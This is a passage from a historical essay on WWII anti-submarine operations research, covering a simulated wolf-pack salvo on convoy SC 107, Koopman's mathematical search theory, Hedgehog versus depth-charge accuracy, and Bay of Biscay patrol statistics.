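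In the new version, eight U-boats line up on each side of SC 107, about 10 kilometres from its centre. Each fires four torpedoes at the middle of the convoy, 64 in all, within about a minute. The number of hits a ship can take depends on its cargo. A ship full of steel can take one, and a tanker or timber ship up to about four. Ships that stay afloat shield those behind them, but later torpedoes can pass through the gaps left by ships that sink.

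| | Actual attacks on SC 107 | Simulated salvo |
|---|---|---|
| U-boats present | 14 | 16 |
| Torpedoes fired | 32, over four days | 64, within minutes |
| Ships sunk | 15 | 29 |
| Ships sunk per U-boat | 1.07 | 1.81 |
| Ships sunk per torpedo | 0.47 | 0.45 |

The salvo sank 70% more ships per U-boat, but no more per torpedo. Its advantage came from making every boat fire, whereas three of the 14 boats in the real battle never fired. The salvo did about as well as the real attacks against the tankers of TM 1, a convoy too small for the tactic to have much advantage.

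The figure of 29 is generous. In his thesis, Lloyd explains that it counts every ship hit at least once, including some that the model left afloat. He assumes the ships left afloat would probably have sunk, as damaged ships that dropped behind a convoy usually did, but U-boats might have had to return to sink them.

The hit rate also depends on the U-boat's firing position. At the best angle, 80 degrees from the convoy's heading, 77% of the torpedoes hit. At 50 degrees only about 25% did, and from straight ahead about 7%. The best figure fell to 59% when the ships were spaced as widely as was typical for slow convoys, instead of as closely as the official record gives for SC 107. The model leaves out SC 107's escorts. The researchers justify this by arguing that the escorts' radar could seldom detect a surfaced U-boat at that distance, and that the escorts could not have reacted before the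 torpedoes were fired.

Lloyd also tested a larger convoy by adding three columns of five ships. The same 64 torpedoes now hit 34 ships instead of 29, or about 60% of the convoy instead of 69%. In the wartime records, losses had stayed constant as convoys grew. Here they rose, but more slowly than the number of ships in the convoy. This supports the view that the salvo would have weakened the case for large convoys without reversing it.

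It is unclear whether 16 U-boats could have reached their places together. Lloyd cites an Admiralty paper on pack tactics that ignored or dismissed simultaneous attacks on the grounds that U-boats could not find a convoy and gather in time. He objects that packs did gather around convoys SC 107 and TM 1, and then attacked one boat at a time. Lloyd and colleagues add that the salvo would have worked even if the boats had fired at somewhat different times. Zigzagging would also have made little difference, because it would have shifted the convoy's centre by at most 300 yards.

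The Germans had the means to try it. Their destroyers already fired massed salvoes, and their steam-driven torpedo could run 13,000 yards, though U-boat captains preferred an electric one that left no trail of bubbles but ran only 5,500. But Dönitz had rejected having a commander at sea direct a group attack. He thought such an officer would be either too far away to know what was happening or too close to do anything but protect his own boat, and he wanted to control operations himself from shore.

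He also had no analysts modelling battles between packs and convoys, who might have shown him that a long-range salvo did not waste torpedoes. Lloyd and colleagues think German military culture was an even greater obstacle. Propaganda celebrated the "aces" who slipped inside a convoy and sank ships at close range, and firing from a distance would have looked like cowardice. Yet caution with torpedoes saved very little. Between November 1942 and June 1943, ten U-boats took 238 torpedoes to sea on 17 patrols and fired only 12% of them. Another 47% stayed in their tubes and racks while the boats' own packs were attacking convoys.

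## The mathematical theory of searching an ocean

The British studies of depth settings, paint and convoy size mostly started from records of past operations. In spring 1942 the new American group, ASWORG, also worked out from theory what a search ought to achieve. A commander who suspected that a U-boat was somewhere in 10,000 square miles of sea needed to know how many hours crews would have to fly to have a good chance of finding it, and how far apart to space their tracks.

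The physicist Philip Morse headed the group. He states in *Search Theory* (1974) that the group's first technical report, which he wrote with R. F. Rinehart and others in May 1942, already covered part of the answer. The Columbia University mathematician Bernard Koopman and his colleagues then developed the theory and collected it in a confidential textbook, *Search and Screening* (1946).

### How wide a strip a crew searches

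Suppose an aircraft flies a long straight course and passes a U-boat at a distance x, measured at the closest point. The chance that the crew detects the boat at some time during the pass is p(x). The analysts called the graph of p(x) against x a lateral range curve. It is usually high near the aircraft's track and falls towards zero farther out.

The area under this curve is the sweep width:

W = ∫ p(x) dx

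Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a crew detects every boat within 2 miles of the track on either side, half of those between 2 and 4 miles, and none beyond. The sweep width is the 4 miles of the inner strip plus half of the 4 miles in the two outer strips, or 6 miles. The crew misses some boats less than 3 miles from the track but detects an equal number farther out, so it finds as many as an imaginary crew that sees every boat in a strip 6 miles wide and none outside it.

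Multiplying the sweep width by the aircraft's speed v gives the sweep rate, Q = vW, which is the area the crew in effect searches per hour. *Offensive Search* gives typical figures in square miles per hour:

| Searcher | Surfaced U-boat | Submerged U-boat |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, by eye in good visibility | 1,250 | about 0 |
| Aircraft, with centimetre-wave radar | 2,500 | about 0 |
| Ship, with radar | 100 | about 0 |
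| Ship, with sonar | 15 | 15 |

At these rates one aircraft with radar could sweep an area 100 miles square in four hours, while five ships with sonar needed about six days. Ships were therefore of little use for searching open sea unless other evidence had narrowed the area. By most estimates, an aircraft's sweep width against a U-boat using a snorkel fell to between a tenth and a hundredth of its usual value, so the same search would take 40 to 400 hours.

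The analysts could measure sweep width without knowing the whole curve. Morse describes a trial in which an observer travels down the middle of a wide band of evenly scattered targets. If the band is 30 miles wide and the observer spots 20 of 100 targets, the sweep width is 20% of 30 miles, or 6 miles. Such tests had to resemble real searches. The wartime sweep width of radar aircraft hunting U-boats was only a third to a half of what the manufacturers claimed, because the manufacturers had tested well-tuned sets with expert operators, while the aircrews were tired and their equipment was worn.

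### Searching at random

A crew that sweeps 10,000 square miles in four hours can still fail to find a U-boat there, because they may cover some water twice and miss other water altogether. The simplest way to allow for this is to assume that the crew follows a random track over the area.

Let the crew fly a total distance L inside an area A, and divide the track into n short legs. Each leg sweeps an area of WL/n. If the boat is equally likely to be anywhere, the chance that one leg finds it is WL/(nA). If the legs are independent of one another, the chance that all of them fail is:

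(1 − WL/(nA))ⁿ

As the legs become shorter and more numerous, this approaches exp(−WL/A). The chance of finding the boat is therefore:

P = 1 − exp(−WL/A)

Coverage is the area swept divided by the area to be searched, or WL/A. At a coverage of 1, the crew has a 63% chance of success. Flying twice as far raises this to 86%, and three times as far to 95%. Each further hour adds less than the one before, because more of it is spent over water the crew has already searched.

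The shape of the lateral range curve does not appear in the formula. Two aircraft with the same sweep width do equally well in a random search, even if one reliably sees boats 3 miles away on each side and the other occasionally sees them at 10 miles. Koopman's *The Theory of Search. I. Kinematic Bases* (1956) draws on the kinetic theory of matter, which treats encounters between moving molecules similarly.

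Although nobody wanted crews to fly at random, Morse thought the random-search formula gave the best forecast for most real searches, because even small navigation errors could undo the advantage of a regular pattern. He added that covering an area evenly still took planning when the individual tracks were random.

### The inverse-cube law of sighting

To find out how much a regular search pattern could help, the analysts needed the shape of the lateral range curve. For visual search, they derived it from the way the eye works. The eye moves over the sea in jumps, stopping for a quarter to half a second at a time, and sees fine detail only within a few degrees of the point it is looking at. Each stop, or glimpse, gives the observer a small chance of noticing the U-boat.

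The chance of spotting a U-boat in a single glimpse is roughly proportional to how large the target looks. Airmen usually noticed the boat's wake first, a flat white streak on the water. An object's apparent area falls with the square of its distance r. Because the wake lies flat, an observer at height h also sees it at a slant, more nearly edge-on the farther away it is, which reduces its apparent area by a further factor of h/r. The chance per glimpse is therefore proportional to h/r³, so doubling the distance cuts it to an eighth.

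The crew gets many glimpses as the aircraft flies past. For a boat at distance x from the track, the chance per glimpse at the closest point is proportional to 1/x³, but the time the aircraft spends at about that distance is proportional to x. The total effect of the glimpses therefore falls as 1/x². If the glimpses are independent, this gives:

p(x) = 1 − exp(−W²/(4πx²))

The curve has long tails. The crew sights 72% of boats at a quarter of the sweep width from the track, 27% at half the sweep width, and 8% at the full sweep width. Only about 70% of the boats it sights are within half a sweep width of the track.

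The law also shows why adding observers has limited value. McCue (1990) explains in *U-Boats in the Bay of Biscay* that two people looking out of the same window have a sweep width only 41% greater than one person's, because the second mostly sees boats that the first would have seen anyway. Doubling an aircraft's speed halves the number of glimpses its crew gets of each boat and narrows the sweep width by 29%, but the aircraft still searches 41% more area per hour.

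Radar is harder to fit into the same scheme. McCue applies the inverse-cube law to it and says that wartime experience supported this. Morse, who took part in the wartime work, describes a good radar in good conditions as much closer to having a definite range, with detection nearly certain well inside it and none far outside. He adds that in rough seas, radar echoes from the waves could hide nearby targets, so crews detected targets best at an intermediate distance.

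### Flying parallel tracks

Now suppose that crews fly long parallel tracks a distance S apart. If they have a definite range and detect everything within half the sweep width on either side, tracks with S equal to W just cover the whole area, and success is certain. With the inverse-cube law, a boat halfway between two such tracks has only a 54% chance of being seen, even after adding the small contributions from tracks farther away. Averaging over every position between the tracks gives:

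P = erf(√π W/2S)

Here erf is the error function from statistics. In more familiar terms, P is the chance that a normally distributed quantity falls within 1.25 × W/S standard deviations of its mean. The coverage is now W/S, so this result can be compared directly with random search:

| Coverage | Definite range, parallel tracks | Inverse cube, parallel tracks | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 47% | 39% |
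| 1 | 100% | 79% | 63% |
| 2 | 100% | 99% | 86% |

Accurate tracks save a lot of flying when a commander wants a high chance of success. A 90% chance requires a coverage of 0.9 with a definite range, 1.3 with the inverse-cube law and 2.3 in a random search. At low coverage the choice of model hardly matters, because even random tracks overlap little.

The inverse-cube curve lies between the other two, and the analyst Alan Washburn, whom McCue quotes, recommended it partly as a compromise, even where nobody could check its assumptions. He called the law "possibly holy" because its integrals worked out so neatly.

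A wrong sweep width could do more damage than the wrong curve. A planner who spaces the tracks by the manufacturer's figure for a radar expects a 79% chance of success. If the true sweep width is a half to a third of that figure, the inverse-cube formula gives a chance of only 47 to 32%. After an unsuccessful search, the planner may then conclude that the area is probably empty, when the crews have left most of it unsearched.

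### Dividing the effort

Usually a commander had some idea of where a U-boat might be, perhaps from a radio bearing or an earlier sighting. Koopman worked out how to use such information. If there is an 80% chance that the boat is in one area and a 20% chance that it is in another of equal size, giving the first area 80% of the flying is not the best plan, although it seems natural.

If crews search at random with coverage c₁ in the first area and c₂ in the second, their overall chance of success is:

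P = 0.8(1 − exp(−c₁)) + 0.2(1 − exp(−c₂))

Extra coverage raises P at a rate of 0.8 exp(−c₁) in the first area and 0.2 exp(−c₂) in the second. At the start these rates are 0.8 and 0.2, so an hour in the first area adds four times as much to P as an hour in the second. Crews should therefore spend all their time in the first area until its rate falls to 0.2. This happens when exp(−c₁) = ¼, at a coverage of ln 4, or about 1.39. After that, crews should divide any further flying equally between the two areas.

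The switch comes when the crews no longer have any reason to prefer the first area. By then they have had a 75% chance of finding the boat if it was there, so the chance that it is there and undetected has fallen from 80% to 20%. The chance that it is in the second area was also 20%, so if the crews have found nothing, the boat is equally likely to be in either area.

With the same total effort as this first stage, the best plan succeeds 60% of the time. Dividing that effort evenly gives each area a coverage of 0.69 and succeeds 50% of the time, and an 80:20 split succeeds about 58% of the time. The gain over an even split is useful but not large, and it depends on the odds being right. If the boat is four times as likely to be in the second area, concentrating on the first succeeds only 15% of the time, while an even split still succeeds 50% of the time.

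If the areas differ in size, crews should start where the probability per square mile is highest. Morse gives an example in which one area covers a fifth of the sea and has a 40% chance of containing the target, while the other covers four fifths and has a 60% chance. The target is more likely to be in the larger area, but the smaller one has a probability density 2.7 times as high. In a random search, crews should search only the smaller area until its coverage reaches about 0.98.

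These answers depend on the random-search formula. With accurate parallel tracks and visual search, the switch in the 80:20 example comes at a coverage of 1.33 instead of 1.39. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, extended Koopman's method to other relationships between effort and detection. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) includes a proof that, even when a search is planned with mistaken odds, the true chance of finding a stationary target approaches 100% if the search goes on long enough. This would have been of little use to a commander whose target was moving and whose aircraft could search for only a limited time.

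### Independent glimpses

Koopman stressed that his methods for calculating detection applied only to independent trials, in which missing a U-boat on one glimpse does not change the chance of missing it on the next. Real glimpses are often not independent. An observer who is tired, or has the sun in his eyes, may miss the U-boat every time, and one who half notices something will look at the same place again.

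Forrest (1975), in *Some Notes on Search, Detection and Localization Modeling*, describes a similar difficulty with sonar and radar. A laboratory can measure an operator's chance of recognising a target by making him decide after every look. In service, he may wait for several echoes before reporting a target, so the laboratory figure is not his chance of reporting one. Search models also often leave out the time crews spend investigating false alarms. Morse suggested allowing for this time by reducing the measured sweep width.

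According to the Operations Research Group's *ORG Summary Report* (1945), one of its members in London obtained the complete British records of U-boat sightings and radar contacts. The analysts worked out a theory to explain them, then checked it against laboratory measurements and trials at sea. The trials were a more independent test than the British records, since the analysts had built the theory to fit those records. Their results went into the US Navy's official anti-submarine doctrine.

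In late 1944 the group had to study radar detection more closely because of the snorkel. In tests on a mock-up, this small target appeared on only some of the antenna's scans at most distances, so a single range could not describe the radar's performance. The group measured the fraction of scans that produced an echo at each distance, then estimated a sweep width using an assumed number of echoes that an operator needed to recognise a target.

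Morse reports a later test of the random-search formula, in which people looked for a particular book among many shelved in no order. The chance of having found the book rose with time roughly as the formula predicts. The searcher in effect covers between 100 and 200 books a minute. At 150 a minute, a four-minute search of 600 books has a coverage of 1 and a 63% chance of success. False alarms, in which people stop to check the wrong book, slow the search but do not seem to change the shape of the probability curve.

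Rescue services have used the theory for decades to look for survivors at sea. The standard American method relied on the inverse-cube law being accurate enough in all search conditions. When the U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) reviewed that method, the records of who had chosen its assumptions, and why, seemed to have been lost. The method's long use is therefore weak evidence that the law fits every kind of search.

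### A U-boat that sees the aircraft first

Survivors in a raft want the searchers to find them, but a U-boat would dive if it detected an aircraft in time. Koopman extended the theory to cover this. Let W be the aircraft's sweep width against a boat that takes no notice, and let W′ be the U-boat's own sweep width for detecting aircraft. If both follow the inverse-cube law, and a boat that detects the aircraft first always escapes, the aircraft's effective sweep width becomes:

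W²/√(W² + W′²)

When an aircraft and a U-boat can detect each other equally well, the aircraft keeps 71% of its sweep width. McCue used sweep widths of 10 miles for an aircraft with an early radar and 30 miles for a U-boat with a search receiver, which reduce the aircraft's effective width to 3.2 miles.

A submerged boat that heard a ship coming could also turn aside and leave the path that the ship's sonar would cover. *Offensive Search* recommends sending ships out side by side, so that a boat escaping from one would run into the path of the next. Only boats near the ends of the line could then get away.

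### What the missing contacts revealed

The theory also gave analysts a firmer basis for comparisons like Blackett's between expected and actual sightings. For the patrols off Morocco in *Offensive Search*, they multiplied the area that crews had swept in each zone by the estimated density of U-boats, assuming a sweep width of 5 miles. They then calculated the sweep width that would have produced the actual number of contacts:

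| Distance from land | Expected contacts | Actual contacts | Effective sweep width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 miles | 83 | 5 | 0.3 miles |
| 200–400 miles | 58 | 5 | 0.5 miles |
| 400–600 miles | 30 | 10 | 1.6 miles |
| 600–800 miles | 20 | 6 | 1.5 miles |

Five miles was evidently too high as an average for real operations. But a lower figure would reduce the expected contacts in every zone by the same proportion, so it cannot explain why crews did about five times as well, relative to expectations, beyond 400 miles as within 200.

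Koopman's formula for a U-boat that sees the aircraft first implies that the boat would need a sweep width of about 16 miles against aircraft, or roughly 8 miles on either side, to cut the aircraft's sweep width from 5 miles to 1.5. Good lookouts or a search receiver might achieve that. To cut it to 0.3 miles, the figure near land, the boat would need to detect aircraft more than 40 miles away on either side, much farther than its lookouts could see. Quick diving therefore cannot explain the near-shore figure by itself, and most of the boats there must already have been under water when the aircraft came by.

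If submergence were the only cause, boats within 200 miles of land would have been on the surface for 6% of the time that aircraft were searching, or less than an hour and a half in a day of continuous patrols. The boats had to surface to recharge their batteries, and they may have done so mostly when few aircraft were patrolling. The density of U-boats was only an estimate, however, and if analysts had placed too many boats near the coast, that error would account for some of the gap.

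A wider effective sweep produces more contacts per hour only if there are enough U-boats to find, so the figures did not quite justify the analysts' conclusion that crews should patrol far from land. At equal U-boat densities, crews would have made about five times as many contacts beyond 400 miles as within 200, but they would have gained nothing if the density was a fifth as high in the more distant area.

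The Trinidad records from autumn 1942 gave more direct evidence of when the boats surfaced. Crews flew 470 hours per contact when searching by eye and 600 when using radar by day, but only about 50 when using radar at night. There were only seven contacts by day and nine at night, but the night contacts came in just a tenth of the total flying time. If the time of day had made no difference, a result that uneven would have occurred by chance less than once in 100,000 times.

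The analysts concluded that radar crews off Trinidad had a contact rate twelve times as high at night because U-boats were staying submerged by day and surfacing after dark, when crews without radar could hardly hope to find them. Darkness may also have helped by hiding the aircraft from the boats' lookouts, and the table does not separate the two effects. The difference was smaller off the American East Coast earlier that year, where radar crews needed 161 hours per contact at night, about a third of their daytime figure. The boats there were probably spending more of the day on the surface.

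The comparison also shows why poor daytime results could mislead a commander about radar. Judged only by the day flights, the sets off Trinidad seemed slightly worse than having no radar. But the crews were searching at the wrong time of day. At the recorded rates, moving 1,000 hours of radar flying from day to night would have raised the expected number of contacts from about two to 21. Those rates would hold only while the U-boats kept surfacing at night.

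## Practice attacks and field analysts in the US Navy's research group

The Navy gave Philip Morse's group a roomful of reports from unsuccessful U-boat hunts. According to *The Story of CNA* (Boroughs, 2017), a history of the group and its successors, the scientists looked at a handful and asked for a week to think instead. They developed a theory of search, but the reports were too haphazard to test it. "We believed our theory, we didn't believe the reports," Morse recalled. To get better figures, the group sent analysts to the bases and studied practice attacks on friendly submarines.

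Captain Wilder Baker, who ran the Atlantic Fleet's new Anti-Submarine Warfare Unit in Boston, had asked for the scientists. In a letter of 16 March 1942 he complained that he could not tell his commander in chief how many hours aircraft were flying on patrol, how many U-boats they sighted or how likely an attack was to succeed. His officers could judge a single attack but lacked the mathematics to analyse many scientifically. He had British studies but doubted that the Navy should accept them without being able to check them. He asked for ten people, five to keep statistics and five to analyse them.

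Morse started work on 1 April. According to HistoryNet, many of the best scientists had already gone to radar, rockets or the atomic bomb, so he recruited half a dozen colleagues from other projects. Merrill, a retired engineer from a US Navy laboratory, writes that Morse preferred theorists to experimenters, and that half of the first recruits were mathematicians. The group had seven members by the beginning of May, 28 by the end of the year, 44 by mid-1943 and 70 to 80 at the end of the war.

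At first the group reported to Baker. In June 1942 most of it moved to Washington and joined the staff of Admiral Ernest King, who commanded the US Fleet. In 1943 King placed it under the Tenth Fleet, a new headquarters for the whole American campaign against U-boats.

The group's members remained civilians. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, the government agency for wartime science, paid them through a contract with Columbia University. The Navy gained mathematicians it did not have in uniform, and their civilian status gave them some protection from naval pressure. Ellis Johnson, who led a separate Navy group studying mines, later said the Navy had invited him into uniform because he caused it too much trouble as a civilian. Morse told his own group not to take credit for successes in combat, because officers had made the decisions.

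### Analysts at the bases

Baker resisted the idea of sending civilians to operational bases, but Morse insisted, and five had left for these bases by July 1942. Some went to the sea frontiers, the regional commands that defended American coastal waters. Those at the headquarters in New York and Miami worked closely with the operations officer, had access to detailed records and helped plan new operations. Those in Trinidad organised the local statistics, worked on submarine hunts and learned how radar sets performed in service. One member sailed on an escort carrier to see how its crews hunted. Another, working from Casablanca, helped lay out a barrier of aircraft and destroyers across the Strait of Gibraltar, which trapped three U-boats.

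According to Boroughs, Morse sent analysts only where a commander had asked for them, and for no more than six months at a time. They then returned to Washington with a better idea of what crews could actually do. In its first year, the group spent more than half its effort in the field.

Each British section advised its own service or command, so the scientists at Coastal Command mainly studied aircraft and those at the Admiralty mainly studied ships. The American group covered both from one office, and until mid-1943 it also had people with the Army's antisubmarine squadrons. It could therefore compare ships with aircraft, or one coast with another, using a single set of records.

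The group kept its records on punched cards, which IBM machines sorted and counted. One file held the technical details of every attack on a U-boat, and others held sightings, sinkings and losses of merchant ships. The staff, mostly enlisted women, updated the main files daily. By 1945 an analyst could quickly answer most of the questions in Baker's letter.

But the cards contained only what crews had reported. *Attacks by Surface Craft* explains that crews wrote down ranges, bearings and times during the battle or later from memory, and rarely knew what the U-boat had done. Ships attacking a submerged U-boat also had nothing like the photographs aircrews could take of their explosions beside a visible one, so nobody could measure how far the ships' charges had missed.

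### Where the submarine had gone

In a practice attack, the analysts knew where the submarine was. Some crews practised on the "attack teacher", a mechanical simulator, and others attacked a real submarine at sea. From mid-1943 the Navy also had a special unit for trying out equipment and tactics, the Anti-Submarine Development Detachment, where members of the group helped to design the trials and analyse the results. The average errors, measured horizontally, were:

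| Weapon and place | Submarine's movement | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Depth charges, simulator | Stationary | 55 yards |
| Depth charges, simulator | 3 knots, straight | 91 yards |
| Depth charges, simulator | 5 knots, straight | 99 yards |
| Depth charges, simulator | 5 knots, highly evasive | 117 yards |
| Depth charges, simulator | 7 knots, straight | 124 yards |
| Depth charges, simulator | 7 knots, evasive | 152 yards |
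| Depth charges, expert team at sea | About 3 knots, evasive | 55 yards |
| Depth charges, crews in training at sea | About 5 knots, highly evasive | 170 yards |
| Hedgehog, at sea | About 3 knots, evasive | 41 yards |

The errors were large because a ship dropping depth charges over its stern lost sonar contact before it released them. Its sonar beam could not tilt far enough down to follow a submarine close in front of it. American ships lost contact at an average of 176 yards in late 1942, and at 279 yards in the last year of the war, when U-boats were diving deeper. The ship still had to pass over the submarine, drop its charges and wait for them to sink, which usually took about a minute or more. Even in 50 seconds, a submarine moving at 7 knots travels nearly 200 yards, and a charge had to explode within about 7 yards of the hull to sink the submarine.

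For a submarine at a given speed, the analysts' reasoning amounts to:

typical miss = √(a + bt² + ct³)

Here t is the blind time. The constant a represents the error in fixing the submarine's position by sonar, b the error in estimating its course and speed, and c its freedom to turn or change speed after the ship has lost contact. When t is short, a matters most. As t grows, the b term makes the miss grow in proportion to t, and the c term makes it grow faster.

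Evasion increased errors on the simulator by only about 20%. Crews did not know in advance whether the submarine would turn and often reacted to turns it had not made, so a submarine that could evade was harder to hit even when it held a straight course.

Hedgehog reduced the blind time by throwing 24 small bombs ahead of the ship while its sonar could still detect the submarine. In these trials the bombs took 12 seconds to fly and sink, during which a submarine at 3 knots moves only 20 yards. The fairest comparison is with the expert team that attacked at sea with depth charges, since its target was also evading at about 3 knots. That team missed by 55 yards, and Hedgehog's error was a quarter smaller. The gain was probably larger for ordinary crews, because the simulator results implied that they would have missed by about 75 yards in the expert team's conditions.

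### From practice errors to sunk U-boats

The analysts used such errors to calculate each weapon's chance of a kill. They assumed that a U-boat was equally likely to be at any depth from 100 to 300 feet. On that assumption, a pattern of nine depth charges had a 6% chance of sinking the U-boat, and a Hedgehog salvo had 28%.

The short blind time was only part of Hedgehog's advantage. Its bombs exploded on contact, so crews did not need to know how deep the U-boat was. The analysts calculated that nine depth charges dropped in the usual way would succeed 24% of the time if their fuzes fired near a hull. Ordinary depth charges missed three quarters of those possible kills because crews did not know the U-boat's depth. The practice errors in the table do not include errors in depth.

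British results at sea allow a comparison with these predictions:

| Period | Kills per depth-charge attack | Kills per Hedgehog attack |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 1943 | 5.4% | – |
| Second half of 1943 | 4.0% | 7.5% |
| First half of 1944 | 6.4% | 15.4% |
| Second half of 1944 | 5.1% | 28.1% |
| January–March 1945 | 7.0% | 23% |
| Predicted | 6% | 28% |

(The online transcription gives 604% for depth charges in the first half of 1944, which is presumably a misprint for 6.4%.)

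The depth-charge figures stayed close to the prediction throughout. This is good evidence that the calculation was roughly right, but it does not show that crews aimed as well in battle as in practice. If they aimed worse but the U-boats were easier to hit than the analysts assumed, the two errors would cancel.

American crews did less well with Hedgehog than the British, sinking a U-boat in only 9.9% of attacks from May 1944 to the end of the war in Europe. Part of the gap comes from counting, because the British left out attacks they thought had no chance of success, including some on wakes and bubbles. Even in practice with ahead-thrown weapons, 24% of attacks were on false targets. The rate was 29% at Key West, where most of the practice attacks took place, and 15% elsewhere. If Hedgehog sank 28% of the real submarines it was aimed at, and a quarter of attacks were on false targets, it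 would sink a submarine in 21% of all attacks. False targets at the practice rate would therefore explain less than half of the American shortfall.

They may have been more common in combat, since crews in practice knew that a submarine was nearby. Combat also took place wherever the U-boat was, even if sonar conditions there were bad. American ships damaged or sank the U-boat in 22% of incidents when sonar conditions were good or fair, but in only 7% when they were poor or bad. A friendly submarine's captain had no reason to fear for his life, so his manoeuvres may not have resembled a U-boat's. Practice was therefore more reliable for comparing weapons under the same conditions than for predicting how many U-boats they would sink.

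### Why Hedgehog started badly

Hedgehog's first results were very disappointing, partly because the earliest predictions had been even higher than 28%. Six attacks with it succeeded between October 1942 and June 1943, and *Large Wolf Packs Battle North Atlantic Convoys* describes its early difficulties as apparently over by then. But the British success rate was only 7.5% in the second half of 1943, and it took another year to reach almost four times that.

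The analysts inferred by elimination that the rise came largely from training and experience, because neither the sonar nor the U-boats' evasive tactics had changed radically. Sternhell and Thorndike state in their preface that their history does not consider the importance of training, and they give no figures for how much practice the Hedgehog crews had.

The practice errors show that skill could make a difference of this size. Compared with what the simulator results implied for their conditions, the expert depth-charge team missed by about 25% less and the crews in training by about 50% more. After allowing for the difficulty of the attack, the experts' error was half that of the trainees. When a pattern of charges is small compared with the typical miss, halving the miss roughly quadruples the chance of a hit.

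Some of the rise may also come from how attacks were assessed. McCartney's dives on wrecks in the English Channel suggest that the Admiralty credited Hedgehog with too many sinkings there in the last year of the war, when its recorded success rate was highest. The final agreement between theory and results is less impressive than it looks, because the theorists had lowered their predictions as they came to understand the weapon better.

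To compare the weapons more fairly, the analysts looked only at Allied incidents from August 1942 to June 1944 in which a ship had used Hedgehog at least once. Hedgehog succeeded in 8% of its attacks and depth charges in 4%. The same ships were using both weapons, so better crews cannot explain the difference. But captains could have saved Hedgehog for good sonar contacts, which would have raised its success rate. On the other hand, the period includes the months when crews were still learning to use it, which would have lowered the rate. A cautious estimate is that Hedgehog doubled the chance of a kill per attack in those years.

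### Attacking again

Even a poor weapon could sink a U-boat if the ships kept finding it again. Suppose that each attack has a chance p of success, and that after a failure the ships have a chance C of regaining contact. If they do not run out of charges:

chance of a kill per hunt = p ÷ (1 − C(1 − p))

Between August 1943 and February 1944, American ships hunting alone regained contact after 68% of their attacks, and coordinated groups after about 90%. If each attack had a 5% chance of success with the same depth charges, a single ship would sink 14% of the U-boats it hunted and a group would sink 34%.

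The records show a difference at least as large. From January 1943 to February 1944, American ships hunting alone in the Atlantic and Mediterranean sank the U-boat in 9 of 176 incidents (5%), and coordinated groups did so in 3 of 18 (17%). From March 1944, ships alone sank it in 5 of 41 incidents (12%) and groups in 21 of 38 (55%). Groups may also have had better-trained crews, so cooperation may not explain the whole difference.

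The chance of a kill also seemed to rise with each further attack on the same submarine. The analysts thought this was because damage accumulated. Another possible reason is that only ships with skilled operators and good sonar conditions could keep contact long enough to make so many attacks.

A group could defeat a U-boat without an accurate attack. On 2 June 1943 the British 2nd Escort Group, led by HMS Starling, found U-202 and made twelve depth-charge attacks without clear sign of success. One ship then held contact while the others patrolled in a square around it, waiting for the U-boat's batteries to run down. After fourteen and a half hours the U-boat had to surface, and the ships fired on it until its crew abandoned it.

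## The Bay of Biscay offensive, measured month by month

U-202 was defeated by its limited batteries, and in the Bay of Biscay Coastal Command tried to exploit the same weakness in the whole Atlantic U-boat fleet. From September 1941, its aircrews patrolled a band of sea too wide for a U-boat to cross underwater on one battery charge, so every boat crossing it would have to surface somewhere within their reach.

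The Bay was the best place to try this because U-boats could hardly avoid it. Most U-boats in the Atlantic used Brest, Lorient, St Nazaire or La Pallice, and had to pass within range of aircraft based in Britain on the way in or out. Elsewhere they were scattered across the ocean. Early in the war, according to McCue, an airman could finish his tour of duty without sighting one.

### How many flying hours the Bay needed

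Late in 1942 analysts worked out how much flying it would take to sight every U-boat that crossed. *Offensive Search* gives their reasoning. They first estimated how long a boat had to spend on the surface while crossing a patrolled band 300 miles wide:

| Share of time on the surface | Average speed | Hours to cross | Hours on the surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 knots | 30 | 30 |
| 50% | 7.2 knots | 42 | 21 |
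| 20% | 4.2 knots | 71 | 14 |
| 10% | 2.4 knots | 125 | 13 |

A U-boat soon gains little by staying submerged for more of its crossing. Cutting its surface time from 20% to 10% adds two days to the crossing and reduces its exposure by only an hour. The analysts therefore took 13 hours of exposure as the minimum for a crossing.

Suppose r boats cross each month and each spends T hours on the surface. A month has about 720 hours, so on average rT/720 boats are on the surface at any moment. If they are spread over an area A, and crews fly h hours with a sweep rate Q (the area they in effect search per hour), then:

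expected sightings = Qh × rT/(720A)

For the number of sightings to equal the number of crossings, this must equal r. The r then cancels, leaving:

h = 720A/(QT)

The patrolled area was about 300 miles square, or 90,000 square miles. With T at 13 hours, the formula gives about 6,200 flying hours a month for metre-wave radar, which swept 800 square miles an hour, and about 1,800 for centimetre radar, which swept 2,800. A long-range aircraft could fly about 50 hours a month, so about 40 aircraft with the new radar would be enough. The number of aircraft needed is the same for 50 crossings a month as for 150, because crews have more boats to find when more are crossing.

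One sighting per crossing is an average. If crews met boats at random, about 37% of the boats would cross unseen, while others would be sighted two or three times.

The next table compares the forecast for metre-wave radar with the recorded results. During the war, the Allies used intelligence to estimate the number of crossings, and McCue later counted them from Dönitz's war diary.

| Period | Flying hours a month | Forecast sightings per 100 crossings | Actual, Allied estimate of crossings | Actual, German count |
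|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–September 1942 | 3,400 | 55 | 43 | 50 |
| October 1942–January 1943 | 3,800 | 61 | 13 | 16 |
| February–July 1943 | 5,500 | 89 | 60 | 62 |
| June and July 1943 only | 7,300 | 117 | 104 | 95 |

The forecast was close in the first period but four times too high in the second, because U-boats had begun to carry receivers that warned them of metre-wave radar. By the third period some aircraft had centimetre radar. If all of them had carried it, 5,500 hours should have produced three sightings per crossing. The analysts suggested that the mixed force's average sweep rate was closer to that of the old radar. This is plausible, but they chose the rate after seeing the results, so the agreement in 1943 is weaker evidence for the formula than the agreement in 1942.

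### Radar against search receivers

The sweep rates below follow from McCue's monthly data and his figure of 130,000 square miles for the area of the Bay. They are based on every boat in the Bay, including submerged ones, so they are far lower than the forecast's rates for surfaced boats.

| Month | Flying hours | Crossings (German count) | Sightings | Sweep rate (square miles an hour) | U-boats sunk |
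|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1942 | 2,600 | 63 | 26 | 249 | 0 |
| July | 3,750 | 47 | 20 | 172 | 2 |
| August | 3,200 | 65 | 37 | 281 | 0 |
| September | 4,100 | 70 | 39 | 213 | 1 |
| October | 4,100 | 87 | 18 | 61 | 1 |
| November | 4,600 | 92 | 19 | 61 | 0 |
| December | 3,400 | 108 | 14 | 59 | 0 |
| January 1943 | 3,130 | 87 | 10 | 61 | 0 |
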